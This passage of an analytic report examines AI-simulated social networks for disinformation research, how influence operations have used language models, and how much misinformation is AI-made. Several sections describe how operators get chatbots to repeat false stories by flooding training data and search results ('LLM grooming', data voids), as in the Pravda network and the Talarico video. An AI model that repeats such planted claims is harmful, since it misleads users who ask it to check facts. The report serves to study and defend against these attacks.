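The paper concludes that its simulated networks have the structure of real platforms, partly because most possible links don't exist and density falls as the network grows. But density is the number of links per user divided by the number of other users, so it falls in any network where the number of users grows faster than the number of links per user, including a random one. The results varied little between runs, which shows that the program builds networks consistently.

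The simulated network is less realistic in the distances between its users. People on real social networks are usually only a few steps apart, but at 100,000 users the simulated paths are about twice as long as in a random network. Buitrago López and colleagues link the long paths to a lack of very well-connected users and of shortcuts created by algorithms. Large platforms have both, so a story may need more shares to spread across the simulated network than across a real one.

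To check behaviour, the researchers had 100,000 simulated users take 500 actions each. Each type of user behaved much as studies of real platforms would predict. But the researchers had used such studies to set the probabilities, so the result mainly confirms that the program applies those probabilities correctly.

Buitrago López and colleagues checked the writing by having Gemini 2.5 Pro score 200 posts by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model from the same family, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.41 for naturalness, 4.54 for consistency with the user's profile and 3.26 for engagingness. Larooij and Törnberg cite evidence that language models favour their own output, and two models from one family may have similar standards for natural writing. Buitrago López and colleagues describe such scoring as a proxy that can't replace validation by people.

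The sample also contained no posts by real people, and without that comparison almost any score can be interpreted as realistic. The researchers take the high scores as a sign of quality and the lower score for engagingness as a sign of realism, since not everyone writes attention-grabbing posts. But if real posts averaged 3.5 for naturalness, the simulated posts' average of 4.41 would suggest that they were too polished.

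These checks show that the program runs reliably and that its posts are fluent. The program is meant for studying disinformation, but the checks did not test whether its simulated users respond to a false story as people would.

### Comparisons with real people

The platform Chirper.ai has more than 65,000 AI accounts, which have written over 7.7 million posts without human input. Buitrago López and colleagues describe a study that compared it with Mastodon, where people write the posts. The AI accounts wrote longer messages, revealed more about themselves, used more emojis and often mentioned accounts that didn't exist. They were also drawn to abusive content, even when nobody had programmed them to be abusive.

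*Green Bots versus Red Bots* (Al Ali, Muntean and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated political partisans with data on real ones. Overall, the simulated partisans leaned towards the correct side, but those on the same side were too alike, and their views were stereotyped.

This lack of variety matters because people with unusual views may be the ones who start spreading a story. Suppose residents' agreement with the clinic story follows a bell curve with an average of 40 on a 100-point scale, and only people above 80 post about it unprompted. If the standard deviation is 20 points, about 680 of the town's 30,000 voters are above 80. If 30,000 simulated voters have the same average but a standard deviation of only 10, about one is above 80, so the simulation has almost nobody to start the rumour.

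Al Ali and colleagues also ran 1,080 structured conversations in which simulated users with different personalities tried different ways of persuading each other. The general patterns fitted existing theories, but beliefs shifted more than they do in people. If a simulator exaggerated every effect equally, researchers could still use it to find the best strategy. For example, if two versions of the clinic story would shift opinion in people by 2 and 3 points, tripling both gives 6 and 9, and the second version still ranks first. But if the simulator multiplies the first effect by four and the second by two, the results are 8 and 6, and the researcher picks the less persuasive version.

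Simulated users can also be too easily swayed by other users' reactions. According to Larooij and Törnberg, an early like or dislike on a comment in OASIS influenced later reactions more strongly than it does among people. An OASIS test of whether a few fake votes could promote the clinic story would therefore probably overstate the danger.

### Imitating particular users

In *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2026) tested how well a model could imitate individuals. They collected posts by American and German legislators on X, and replies by ordinary users, from the first half of 2023. They then used a small Llama model to try to reproduce what a given person had written. In one version, they gave the model only a prompt with information about the person or examples of their past replies. In the other, they first trained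 it on real users' writing.

The table shows the average BLEU score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words and short phrases the imitation shares with the original.

| Text | Prompt only | After training |
|---|---|---|
| English posts | 0.015 | 0.085 |
| English replies | 0.019 | 0.239 |
| German posts | 0.009 | 0.025 |
| German replies | 0.005 | 0.021 |

Two people can make the same point in different words, so a low score isn't necessarily a failure. But training also brought the imitations closer to the originals in meaning. The German replies produced with only a prompt were almost twice as long as the real ones.

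Münker and colleagues attribute the better English results largely to the models' original training data, which contained more English text. Their own collection also had 17.8 million English replies but only 185,000 German ones, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of having more examples.

A separate model predicted whether a user would reply to a post. It was right about 97 per cent of the time in English and 70 per cent in German, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers treated a missing reply as a decision not to reply, although the user may never have seen the post.

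They recommend measuring realism before running a simulation, reporting it alongside the results, and using a simulation only in the setting where researchers have tested it. They also think that prompting alone, which is how the Murcia simulator produces its posts, is often insufficient. A much larger model of late 2026 might imitate people better from a prompt than the small model in the experiment did. However, the experiment covered only the most active users and single messages, so it provides little evidence about the less active majority or about how anyone behaves in a long argument.

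### Believing and sharing falsehoods

For disinformation research, the most relevant test is whether simulated users believe and share the same false stories as people. The evidence is mixed. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, which Larooij and Törnberg describe, false political news spread faster than other false news, and the link between personality and sharing matched earlier research. Data leakage could explain both results.

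In *MOSAIC*, by contrast, false news spread less than accurate news, the opposite of what studies of people have found. A simulator that gets this wrong could still pass Liu and colleagues' test, which compares false stories only with each other. *MOSAIC*'s survey compared people and simulated users directly, but it included too few false posts to show which kinds of false story the simulated users resist more than people do.

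### The model behind the persona

A simulated user consists of a persona written by the researcher, such as a retired nurse, and a language model that plays the part. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, measured how much each contributes to the attention a user gets. They ran 214 simulations of a social network in which two, three or four different models played the users, and rotated which model played which persona.

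| Models in the network | Variation in comments per post explained by the model | Explained by the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The same persona received an average of 11.5 comments per post when OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b played it and 8.9 when Magistral-Small did. From word patterns alone, the researchers could identify the model 92 per cent of the time and the persona 33 per cent of the time, which is still 14 times better than chance.

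These results have no human baseline. The personas came from AI accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have been less distinctive than descriptions of real people. The experiment also measured comments, and a model that attracts comments may not change anyone's beliefs.

Even so, the results suggest that if one model plays the attackers and another plays the residents, a simulated campaign may do well only because the attackers' model writes in a style that draws comments. Researchers could check this by swapping the two models and running the campaign again. Using a single model for everyone avoids the problem, but then the residents all share some habits.

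### Misuse

Better validation would also make a simulator more useful to attackers. Calder Mills has too few voters for the consultant to test small differences between messages there. With an accurate simulation, the consultant could test a thousand versions of the clinic story overnight without alerting anyone, then post the best three, only one of which would need to work.

Someone could use the framework developed by Pastor-Galindo and colleagues to find the attack most likely to swing a vote. They also warn that someone could connect a simulated network to real platforms and run campaigns from it. They compare the problem to research on cyberattacks, which can help both attackers and defenders. They want researchers to justify such work carefully and direct it towards socially beneficial uses, such as testing countermeasures and teaching people to recognise manipulation. They also call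 for specialists in AI, psychology and the social sciences to work together.

Buitrago López and colleagues similarly ask users to keep experiments in controlled settings and limit them to defence, analysis and training. These are sensible rules for researchers, but an attacker could ignore them and build a simulator from open-source programs such as *MOSAIC*.

Pastor-Galindo and colleagues also suggest adding real social media data to make the scenarios more realistic. This would help with validation, but it would also give an attacker a better model of the target audience.

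Münker and colleagues needed real people's messages to test whether their imitations of those people were realistic. But the people had not agreed to this use, and a good imitation could help someone impersonate them. The researchers published their code but withheld the messages and the trained models. This protects the people they studied but prevents outsiders from repeating the test with the same data.

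## How influence operations have used generative AI

Researchers can run a simulated campaign with and without AI, but they can almost never make that comparison for a real operation. They can come close with one Russia-linked website, which in 2023 stopped copying articles and began rewriting them with a language model.

### DC Weekly before and after AI

The website, DC Weekly, posed as an American news outlet and listed journalists who didn't exist. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied it in a paper that shares the title *Generative Propaganda* with the study of Taiwan and India. The site helped launder more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, by giving them a source that looked respectable. One claimed that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of social media users and members of Congress repeated it. The site's other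 articles were probably there to make it look like a working newspaper to anyone who browsed it.

At first the operators copied these background articles word for word, mostly from the Gateway Pundit, a far-right American site, and the Russian state outlet RT, changing little except the name of the source. From 20 September 2023, searches for the exact wording found nothing. The researchers could still match many articles to a source from the same day with the same facts, quotations and pictures, so the articles were being rewritten. An article from the first day carried a notice that GPT-3 had generated it. Others included notes in the model's output about its instructions, for example that the text favoured Republicans. Some also contained a score for how important the original story was, so the operators apparently used the model to choose articles as well as rewrite them.

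Wack and colleagues collected the site's posts before the BBC exposed the operation that December, and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Output had fallen in the two months before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the effect. But the fall also suggests that something else was changing at the site. The researchers can't rule out that the operators were preparing a relaunch with more money or staff.

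Copying an article costs almost nothing, so cheaper writing is unlikely to be the main reason for the increase. The model probably helped more by increasing the supply of usable articles. An operator who copies has to find articles that already have the right slant, and few outlets publish them. With a model, the operators could rewrite a Fox News report or a Russian-language article as English prose that was cynical about NATO and American politicians.

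The mix of subjects also changed. The researchers used a separate language model to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly each article fitted a description.

| Description | June 2023, before AI | October 2023, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| International news | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October explains some of the shift, but articles mentioned guns and crime more often even after the researchers allowed for coverage of Israel and Ukraine. The operators may have wanted this mix, or it may have been a side effect of the new sources.

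The paper's claim that the range of topics widened is on weaker ground. The researchers used a statistical model to divide each article among 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of topic i. H is 0 for an article about a single topic and rises as the shares become more even. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, but this average measures how mixed individual articles are. A site with half its articles purely about guns and half purely about football would score 0, the same as a site only about guns. Pooling the topic shares of all the articles before calculating H would measure the range of the whole site. The longer list of sources is better evidence that the range widened.

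To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues had 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets raised agreement with the articles' main points well above the baseline. The copied articles raised it slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods. The earlier articles came from established partisan outlets, so the model's articles were roughly as persuasive as the work of professional writers. This is consistent with what Goldstein and colleagues found in their survey using GPT-3.

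The study therefore measures AI's effect on the number of articles and how persuasive each one was, but not on how many people they reached. Nobody knows whether the extra background articles helped the yacht story spread. The operators evidently found the method useful, as they soon set up several similar sites posing as newspapers from other American cities.

### What AI companies have reported

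Companies that run language models can see what their users ask for, but outsiders can't. OpenAI publishes many of its cases, and exposed 30 covert influence operations in the two and a half years to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he began investigating them at OpenAI. In Category 1, content stays on one platform and few real people pick it up. In Category 2, it appears on several platforms but still gets little response. In Category 3, some real users begin to spread it. In Category 4, it reaches the news media, and in Category 5, a public figure takes it up. In Category 6, it leads to a change of policy or a call for violence. Because the scale measures how far content spreads, an operation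 can score highly without changing anybody's mind.

The table covers three operations from 2026 and cases from 2025, including an Iranian network that OpenAI described and a group called Storm-2035 (OpenAI, 2025). The "Bogus Bylines" operation has two rows because OpenAI rated its articles and comments separately.

| Operation and date of report | Likely origin | Main use of the model | Measured audience | Category |
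|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian network, early 2025 | Iran | Social media posts | 157 followers on one X account; under ten reactions to a typical post | Low 2 |
| Storm-2035, 2025 | Iran | Posts by supposed Latinos | 150 to 350 views a post; no likes or shares | 1 |
| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Russia | Promotional posts and replies | Few views; 10,000 to 20,000 followers on a typical Telegram channel | Low 3 |
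| Bogus Bylines comments, October 2026 | Iran | Comments in English and Persian | Few views, likes or replies | 2 |
| Bogus Bylines articles, October 2026 | Iran | Polishing articles and pitching them to editors | Almost 100 articles; one outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers | 4 |
| Dark Clark, October 2026 | Russia | Internal reports | Press coverage in Peru and Poland; reaction from a member of the European Parliament | 5 |

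The operators of Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists and offered articles under their names to small and medium-sized publications, mostly on the conflict between the United States and Iran. They used ChatGPT to polish the articles and draft the emails to editors. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that about a dozen outlets ran the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. At least 21 appeared in the Middle East Monitor, a British site, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Another outlet was the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone who signs up can post without review, so placing an article there is much easier than getting one past an editor.

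OpenAI thinks a commercial firm may have been running the campaign for a client, but couldn't identify it. The follower count in the table belongs to one outlet, and most followers of a page never see a given article. Even so, the same operators got far more reach from their articles than from their comments. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who also worked on the DC Weekly study, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have found it much harder a few years ago to write English that real outlets accepted. Generative AI may therefore have increased this operation's reach as well as lowering its costs.

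Dark Clark, a Russian influence operation, targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its operators used a fake persona to run a supposed research centre and hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The researchers wrote much of what the centre published. The operators used ChatGPT to write some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but mostly to write reports to their superiors.

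One of those reports describes the incident behind the Category 5 rating. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they emailed schools, posing as an education authority in Peru, and told them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported on one such event. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring people who supported Bandera from entering Poland.

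Someone could write such an email without AI in ten minutes. OpenAI also warns that the same operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. The press reports confirm that a school held the event, but the published evidence that the operators caused it seems to come largely from the operators themselves.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* described accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community with an address in Israel. The institute's website claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts and ranked countries by "sovereignty" in a way that flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. One, on migration, carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science. ChatGPT wrote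 posts advertising the website's articles and replies asking Substack users to follow the institute, but it wrote none of the articles. The institute disputed press coverage of the case, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

The ratings of 4 and 5 may not reflect a general improvement in operations since May 2024, when, as The Record noted, none in OpenAI's report had scored above 2. The highest score among 30 operations will tend to exceed the highest among the first few even without any such improvement, and the two that scored highest relied on methods much older than ChatGPT. Nimmo told Michigan Public (2024) that AI could increase output and improve translation but didn't solve the main problem of distribution. The later cases mostly support this, with the partial exception of the Iranian articles.

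Other companies describe similar uses. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) reviews reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and concludes that attackers use models to speed up existing work but rarely to carry out novel attacks. Its examples from influence operations include discrediting activists and rewriting genuine news articles with a political slant, as DC Weekly did. Google reported in January 2025 that operators used its Gemini models to do research, develop personas and messaging, and translate content, and that Iranian groups accounted for three-quarters of this use.

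Anthropic described a more automated case that April, in which a commercial service had Claude decide when more than 100 fake accounts should comment on, like or share real people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though no post went viral. This is closer to the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warn about than any case in the table. Microsoft found more than 200 instances of foreign adversaries making fake content with AI in July 2025, over twice as many as in July 2024, though such counts depend partly on how hard the company looked.

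### The jobs the models do

The operations in these cases most often use generative AI to write short posts and comments, and this use has had the least visible effect. They use it less often to write longer articles.

Translation is harder to separate from writing, because operators tend to give instructions in their own language and ask for text in another. The Burke Institute's promoters wrote prompts in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove signs that the author was Russian. OpenAI (2025) reported that a Russia-linked operation called Stop News produced French posts about Africa and English ones about Ukraine. Translation without a good model can produce errors like the one in an article on the Burke Institute's website, which calls Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

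Almost every case involves fake personas, such as the seven journalists and the supposed Latinos. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a less familiar use of them in a campaign of likely Chinese origin. The operators posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer to keep criticising the United States. The fake accounts didn't need their own audience because the influencer already had one.

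In planning, influence operations have mostly used generative AI for office work. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign against American tariffs that had ChatGPT edit work reports and help design a system for monitoring social media. Another asked for code to automate logins. ChatGPT has sometimes refused to plan the campaign itself. It would not help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), but it did edit status reports for the same user on a much wider set of operations.

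The operators in these cases targeted countries, languages and communities. None of the published details show a model using personal data to write to individual voters. The closest examples are replies to particular Substack users and emails to particular editors, which respond to what somebody has written or might publish and don't need a psychological profile. Individual tailoring added less than half a point in the largest experiment, so operators may have little to gain from it. Scammers seem to put more effort into tailoring messages to groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that used golf-themed messages to find victims for investment fraud.

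Tailoring could also be happening where OpenAI can't see it. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* notes that the operators of reported AI-driven networks for targeted influence typically hire specialised services rather than rely on general providers. An investigator at the detection company Alethea told Axios that generative AI has made such services cheaper to set up, so more firms can now offer them (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025).

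### What company reports miss

An AI company can see only what people do with its own tools. If an operator writes posts with ChatGPT, makes videos with another company's tool and keeps the mailing list in a spreadsheet, OpenAI sees only the posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. The finding that Dark Clark used AI mainly for paperwork is uncertain for the same reason, since its operators may have used other tools for other work. No company would have seen work they did with a small open model on their own computer.

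The operations that companies catch are also unlikely to be typical. Linvill suggested to NPR that the Russian operators helped to get themselves caught by trying to save effort on their reports. As an invented example, suppose that 25 careless operations and 100 careful ones use a company's model, and that the company catches 80 per cent of the careless ones and 10 per cent of the careful ones. Two-thirds of the 30 cases it then published would be careless, although careless operations make up only a fifth of the total. If careful operators are also better at finding an audience, the published cases will make AI-assisted campaigns look weaker than they are.

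The companies also have an interest in how the cases look. A report that shows an operation caught early, with little harm done, reflects well on the company's monitoring. OpenAI concluded that its October operations resembled those of the "pre-AI age" with some of the work made easier, which may well be right but also suits a company that sells AI. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes Chinese accounts that joined arguments over AI policy, including a campaign that criticised data centres. OpenAI needs data centres, and evidence of foreign involvement can make local opponents of a new site look as if they have been manipulated. These interests don't make the reports false, but they are a reason to want the underlying data, which companies rarely release in full.

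Investigators who start from published content can find operations whatever model the operators used, but only if something in the content reveals them. Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, is easy to find because it emails its fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. The operators presumably expect a debunking to bring the fakes a larger audience than their own accounts can.

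The most useful check would be to compare the two kinds of evidence and count the operations that one method found and the other missed. Government agencies used to help by exchanging information with companies, but Axios reported in August 2025 that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA had each cut the offices that did so.

### Getting chatbots to repeat false claims

Some operations may now target chatbots as well as people. If a chatbot repeats a false story, the operator can reach people without having followers, and those people hear the story from a source they chose to ask.

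One way a false claim can get into a model's answers is through its training data. If the claim appears on enough of the web pages in that data, the model may learn it. This takes months because a new model has to come out first, and developers can leave out sites they distrust. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes how the developers of a multilingual model removed sites under EU sanctions and a large Russian propaganda network from its training data.

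The quicker way is through retrieval. Many chatbots search the web when a user asks about recent events, add text from the pages they find to the prompt, and write an answer based on it. A page published in the morning can affect an answer that afternoon, without any change to the model.

Both methods work best in a "data void", a topic on which few reliable pages exist. Ten pages that give the wrong capital of France will not change a chatbot's answer. But suppose the consultant in Calder Mills puts the clinic story on ten websites with names like *Calder Valley Courier*, and a resident asks a chatbot whether the clinic is closing. The only other page may be a two-year-old list of opening hours, so the chatbot would find nothing recent that contradicts the story. The town clerk could fill much of the void by publishing a denial with the date on it.

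The propaganda network that *TildeOpen LLM* filtered out is known as Portal Kombat or the Pravda network. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024, when it had more than 190 websites in many languages. It published over 3.6 million articles that year, or nearly 10,000 a day. Investigators inferred from this volume that the network was probably meant to fill training data, a tactic they called "LLM grooming", but operators paid by the article would also produce a great many articles.

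NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 with questions about 15 false claims that the network had spread, and found that they repeated them about a third of the time. One of the claims was that Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. When asked why he had done so, six of the ten chatbots accepted the claim, and one cited three articles as evidence, according to Daily Declaration (2025).

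### The fake video about James Talarico

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a man claimed to be a former pupil of James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, and accused him of sexual assault. The real former pupil told Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) that he was not the man in the video. More than 850,000 people viewed it in a day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). The network analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group that made a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice-president.

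The next morning, NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview (the summary above search results) and Microsoft's Copilot all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the claim. These tools must have found it on the web, since companies don't retrain models overnight.

A plain "yes" to the question would be literally true, because someone had accused Talarico, but it would badly mislead a voter because the accuser was fake. A useful answer would have to add that the claim came from an anonymous video that no news organisation had confirmed. Search engines often warn users when results on a topic are scarce or changing fast, and chatbots could do the same.

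Storm-1516 may have been trying to influence chatbots, or it may only have wanted views on X, and chatbots spread the accusation without that being its aim. No one has published how many voters asked a chatbot about the accusation, so the chatbots' share of the damage is unknown. It could be tiny compared with the effect of the 850,000 views, but a chatbot's answer could also affect each person more than a view does, because people who ask a chatbot are often trying to check whether something is true.

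### Why the audits disagree

NewsGuard has continued to find that chatbots often repeat false claims. In its January 2026 audit, 11 tools repeated false claims on controversial news topics more than 28 per cent of the time. Other tests have found much lower rates. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots about Kremlin disinformation. About 5 per cent of the answers repeated a false claim, and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked sites, often with a warning. They concluded that such references come mostly from gaps in reliable coverage and found little evidence of successful grooming.

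In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than the search engines, while AI summaries above search results did worse (Huo, 2026, *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*).

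The way auditors choose their questions explains much of the disagreement. In a June 2024 audit, NewsGuard asked chatbots about each of 19 false stories in three ways: with a neutral question, with a leading question that assumed the story was true, and with an open request for disinformation. Suppose a chatbot fails 5 per cent of the neutral questions, 20 per cent of the leading ones and 70 per cent of the requests for disinformation. Its average failure rate is about 32 per cent, but someone who asks a neutral question gets a false answer one time in twenty. The requests for disinformation are a fair test of a different risk, which is that a chatbot will help a propagandist.

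The choice of topic may matter even more. NPR also asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot rejected the premise, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The question about Truth Social also had a false premise, and it fooled six chatbots out of ten. Newer models may explain some of the improvement, but the shelling of a world heritage site also gets much more news coverage than a ban that never happened.

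A newer model can still fail on an obscure claim. Decode39 describes a 2026 audit that tested Claude with a fabricated statement, attributed to Human Rights Watch and spread by eleven Pravda sites, that 450 Ukrainians were dying every month while crossing a river to avoid the draft. Ukrainian officials had counted 70 such deaths on all the country's borders in four years, but a chatbot would have to find that figure and connect it to the claim.

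One chatbot could produce both sets of results. If it repeated false claims 33 per cent of the time on obscure topics and 2 per cent on well-covered ones, an audit made up entirely of obscure claims would give a rate of 33 per cent. An audit with a tenth of its questions on obscure claims and the rest on well-covered ones would give about 5 per cent. Neither figure is the chance that an ordinary answer is false, because most people ask about other things. To estimate that, auditors would need a random sample of real users' questions, which only the companies have.

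NewsGuard sells its catalogue of false claims to technology companies, so it has some interest in finding that chatbots need it. But its method is suited to testing what an operator could exploit, since an operator can choose the topic and will prefer one that reporters have ignored. Timing also matters, because new claims have had little coverage. Gemini and Copilot failed on the Talarico video within a day of its release, before fact-checks were widely available, and an auditor who asked the same question two weeks later would probably have found nothing wrong.

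## How much misinformation is made with AI, and whether it has changed beliefs or votes

A chatbot's failure rate depends on which questions the auditors ask. Similarly, estimates of how much misinformation comes from AI vary because they are shares of different totals. The table gives made-up figures for one month in Calder Mills.

| Measure | AI-made | Total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checks | 5 | 20 | 25% |
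| Posts that residents flagged | 24 | 200 | 12% |
| Views of false posts | 1,000 | 20,000 | 5% |
| Views of all posts | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Fact-checkers can cover only a few items, and they may prefer AI fakes because these are new and can be shown to be false. People flag posts that look suspicious, so clumsy fakes are more likely to be checked. A fact-check also counts once whether ten people or a million saw the fake. AI fakes could therefore account for a quarter of a month's fact-checks but only one in a thousand views on a platform.

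### Figures from 2024 to 2026

The American figures for 2024 are low. In December of that year, Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1 per cent of all fact-checked misinformation on its platforms around the year's major elections. The News Literacy Project, an American education charity, found generative AI in about 6 per cent of the false election claims it collected. The two figures are compatible because Meta measured political AI content as a share of misinformation on every subject, including health and celebrity hoaxes, which makes its percentage smaller.

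The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), a network of fact-checkers, publishes monthly counts of fact-checks. Its coordinator, Tommaso Canetta, told the EESC, an EU advisory body, that the network sends a questionnaire to 55 member organisations each month. Not all of them contribute. EDMO (2025) counted 1,517 fact-checks from 31 organisations for September 2025. EDMO's *Monthly brief no. 53* (2025) reported 1,722 from 32 organisations for October, and its *Rapport mensuel n° 57* (2026) reported 1,253 from 32 for February 2026.

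AI-generated disinformation reached a new record in October 2025, according to EDMO's *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 53 is out*. The next brief reported that pro-Russian and xenophobic disinformation increasingly relied on generative AI, and EDMO's *La désinformation générée par l'IA progresse et crée des réalités parallèles* (2026) reported further growth in January. The two briefs after that led with international crises and the Olympics, according to the headlines listed in BECID's *Monthly fact-checking brief no. 60 is out*. Headlines reflect what the editors found most newsworthy, so they don't show whether AI content had declined.

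Changes in the total number of articles can also change the AI share. If the fact-checkers had written 200 articles about AI fakes in both October and February, the share would have risen from 11.6 to 16 per cent only because they wrote fewer articles about everything else.

By the autumn of 2026, two of the five most widely circulated false stories in Europe included AI-generated content, according to EDMO's *After Ceuta, Disinformation Fuels Racism and Religious Intolerance* (2026). One consisted of AI-generated content about floods in Nepal and Tibet. The other, about Ukrainians forcibly taken to the front, mixed AI-generated and otherwise misleading material. EDMO labels the remaining three, including a story about immigrant women queuing for free childcare in Amsterdam, only as misleading content.

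*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes. Compared with the other misleading posts, the AI-generated ones tended to be more entertaining and to come from smaller accounts. They were more likely to go viral, but were slightly less believable and less harmful. But a post has to attract some attention before anyone writes a note on it, so the sample leaves out the many AI fakes that nobody noticed.

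Before generative AI was widely available, Allen, Howland and colleagues (2020) estimated that fake news made up 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media diet. Only the platforms have the records needed to work out how much of the present figure comes from AI, and even they would struggle with text. Readers can't reliably recognise AI writing, so nearly all these counts are of pictures, sound and video. The consultant's 5,000 posts about the clinic would probably not appear as AI-made in any of them.

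### What 112 fact-checks can show

The most detailed British evidence comes from *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026), a study by the fact-checking charity Full Fact and the University of Westminster. It examined 112 fact-checks that Full Fact published between January 2025 and March 2026, covering content that people in Britain had seen tens of millions of times. The researchers judged how misleading each claim was and whether it could cause or contribute to a specific harm, such as a riot, a financial loss or damage to someone's health.

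| Question | Result | Fact-checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| How misleading? | Substantively false or misleading | 94 | 83.9% |
| | Only narrowly inaccurate | 18 | 16.1% |
| Potential for a specific harm? | Substantive | 46 | 41.1% |
| | Little or none | 66 | 58.9% |
| Did AI play a part? | Certainly | 33 | 29.5% |
| | "Almost certainly" | 13 | 11.6% |
| | Weaker wording, or not assessed | 66 | 58.9% |

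The numbers 46 and 66 turn up under both harm and AI involvement by coincidence.

Of the 66 claims with little or no potential for harm, 24 were believed by too few people, 19 were about subjects that didn't matter, 17 were only slightly inaccurate, and 6 were believed by people who had no motive or no means to act on them. A fake video of a minister announcing a policy can therefore get many views and still cause no harm.

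The study can't show how common AI misinformation is, because the researchers built the sample by searching Full Fact's website for words such as "AI" and "artificial". Every item was a claim that Full Fact had chosen to check and linked at least tentatively to AI. To calculate AI's share of misinformation, the researchers would also have needed the fact-checks that didn't mention AI. If Full Fact had published 1,000 articles over the same 15 months, the 112 in the sample would be 11.2 per cent and the 33 certain cases 3.3 per cent.

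The share of all AI fakes that could do harm is probably lower than 41 per cent, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that seem important. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues describe their sample as a snapshot. They also write that more people in Britain see AI-generated falsehoods than ever before. That is very likely true, but the sample can't show it because it includes no earlier period for comparison.

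### The argument from demand

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They addressed three fears, about the quantity, quality and personalisation of misinformation.

Making more false stories leads people to read more of them only if there were too few before, or if people wanted some that they couldn't find. Simon and colleagues see no sign of either. Suppose people in a town will read 1,000 false posts a month and 5,000 are already available. Adding another 45,000 changes which posts they read but not how many. If only 200 had been available, the extra posts would have increased the number they read.

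Their evidence is that false stories are free and easy to find, yet the average internet user consumes very little of them. A small and very active group consumes most, and its members are distinguished by low trust in institutions or strong partisanship, not by better access. Attention is also limited, so only a certain amount of content can go viral, whether people or AI write it.

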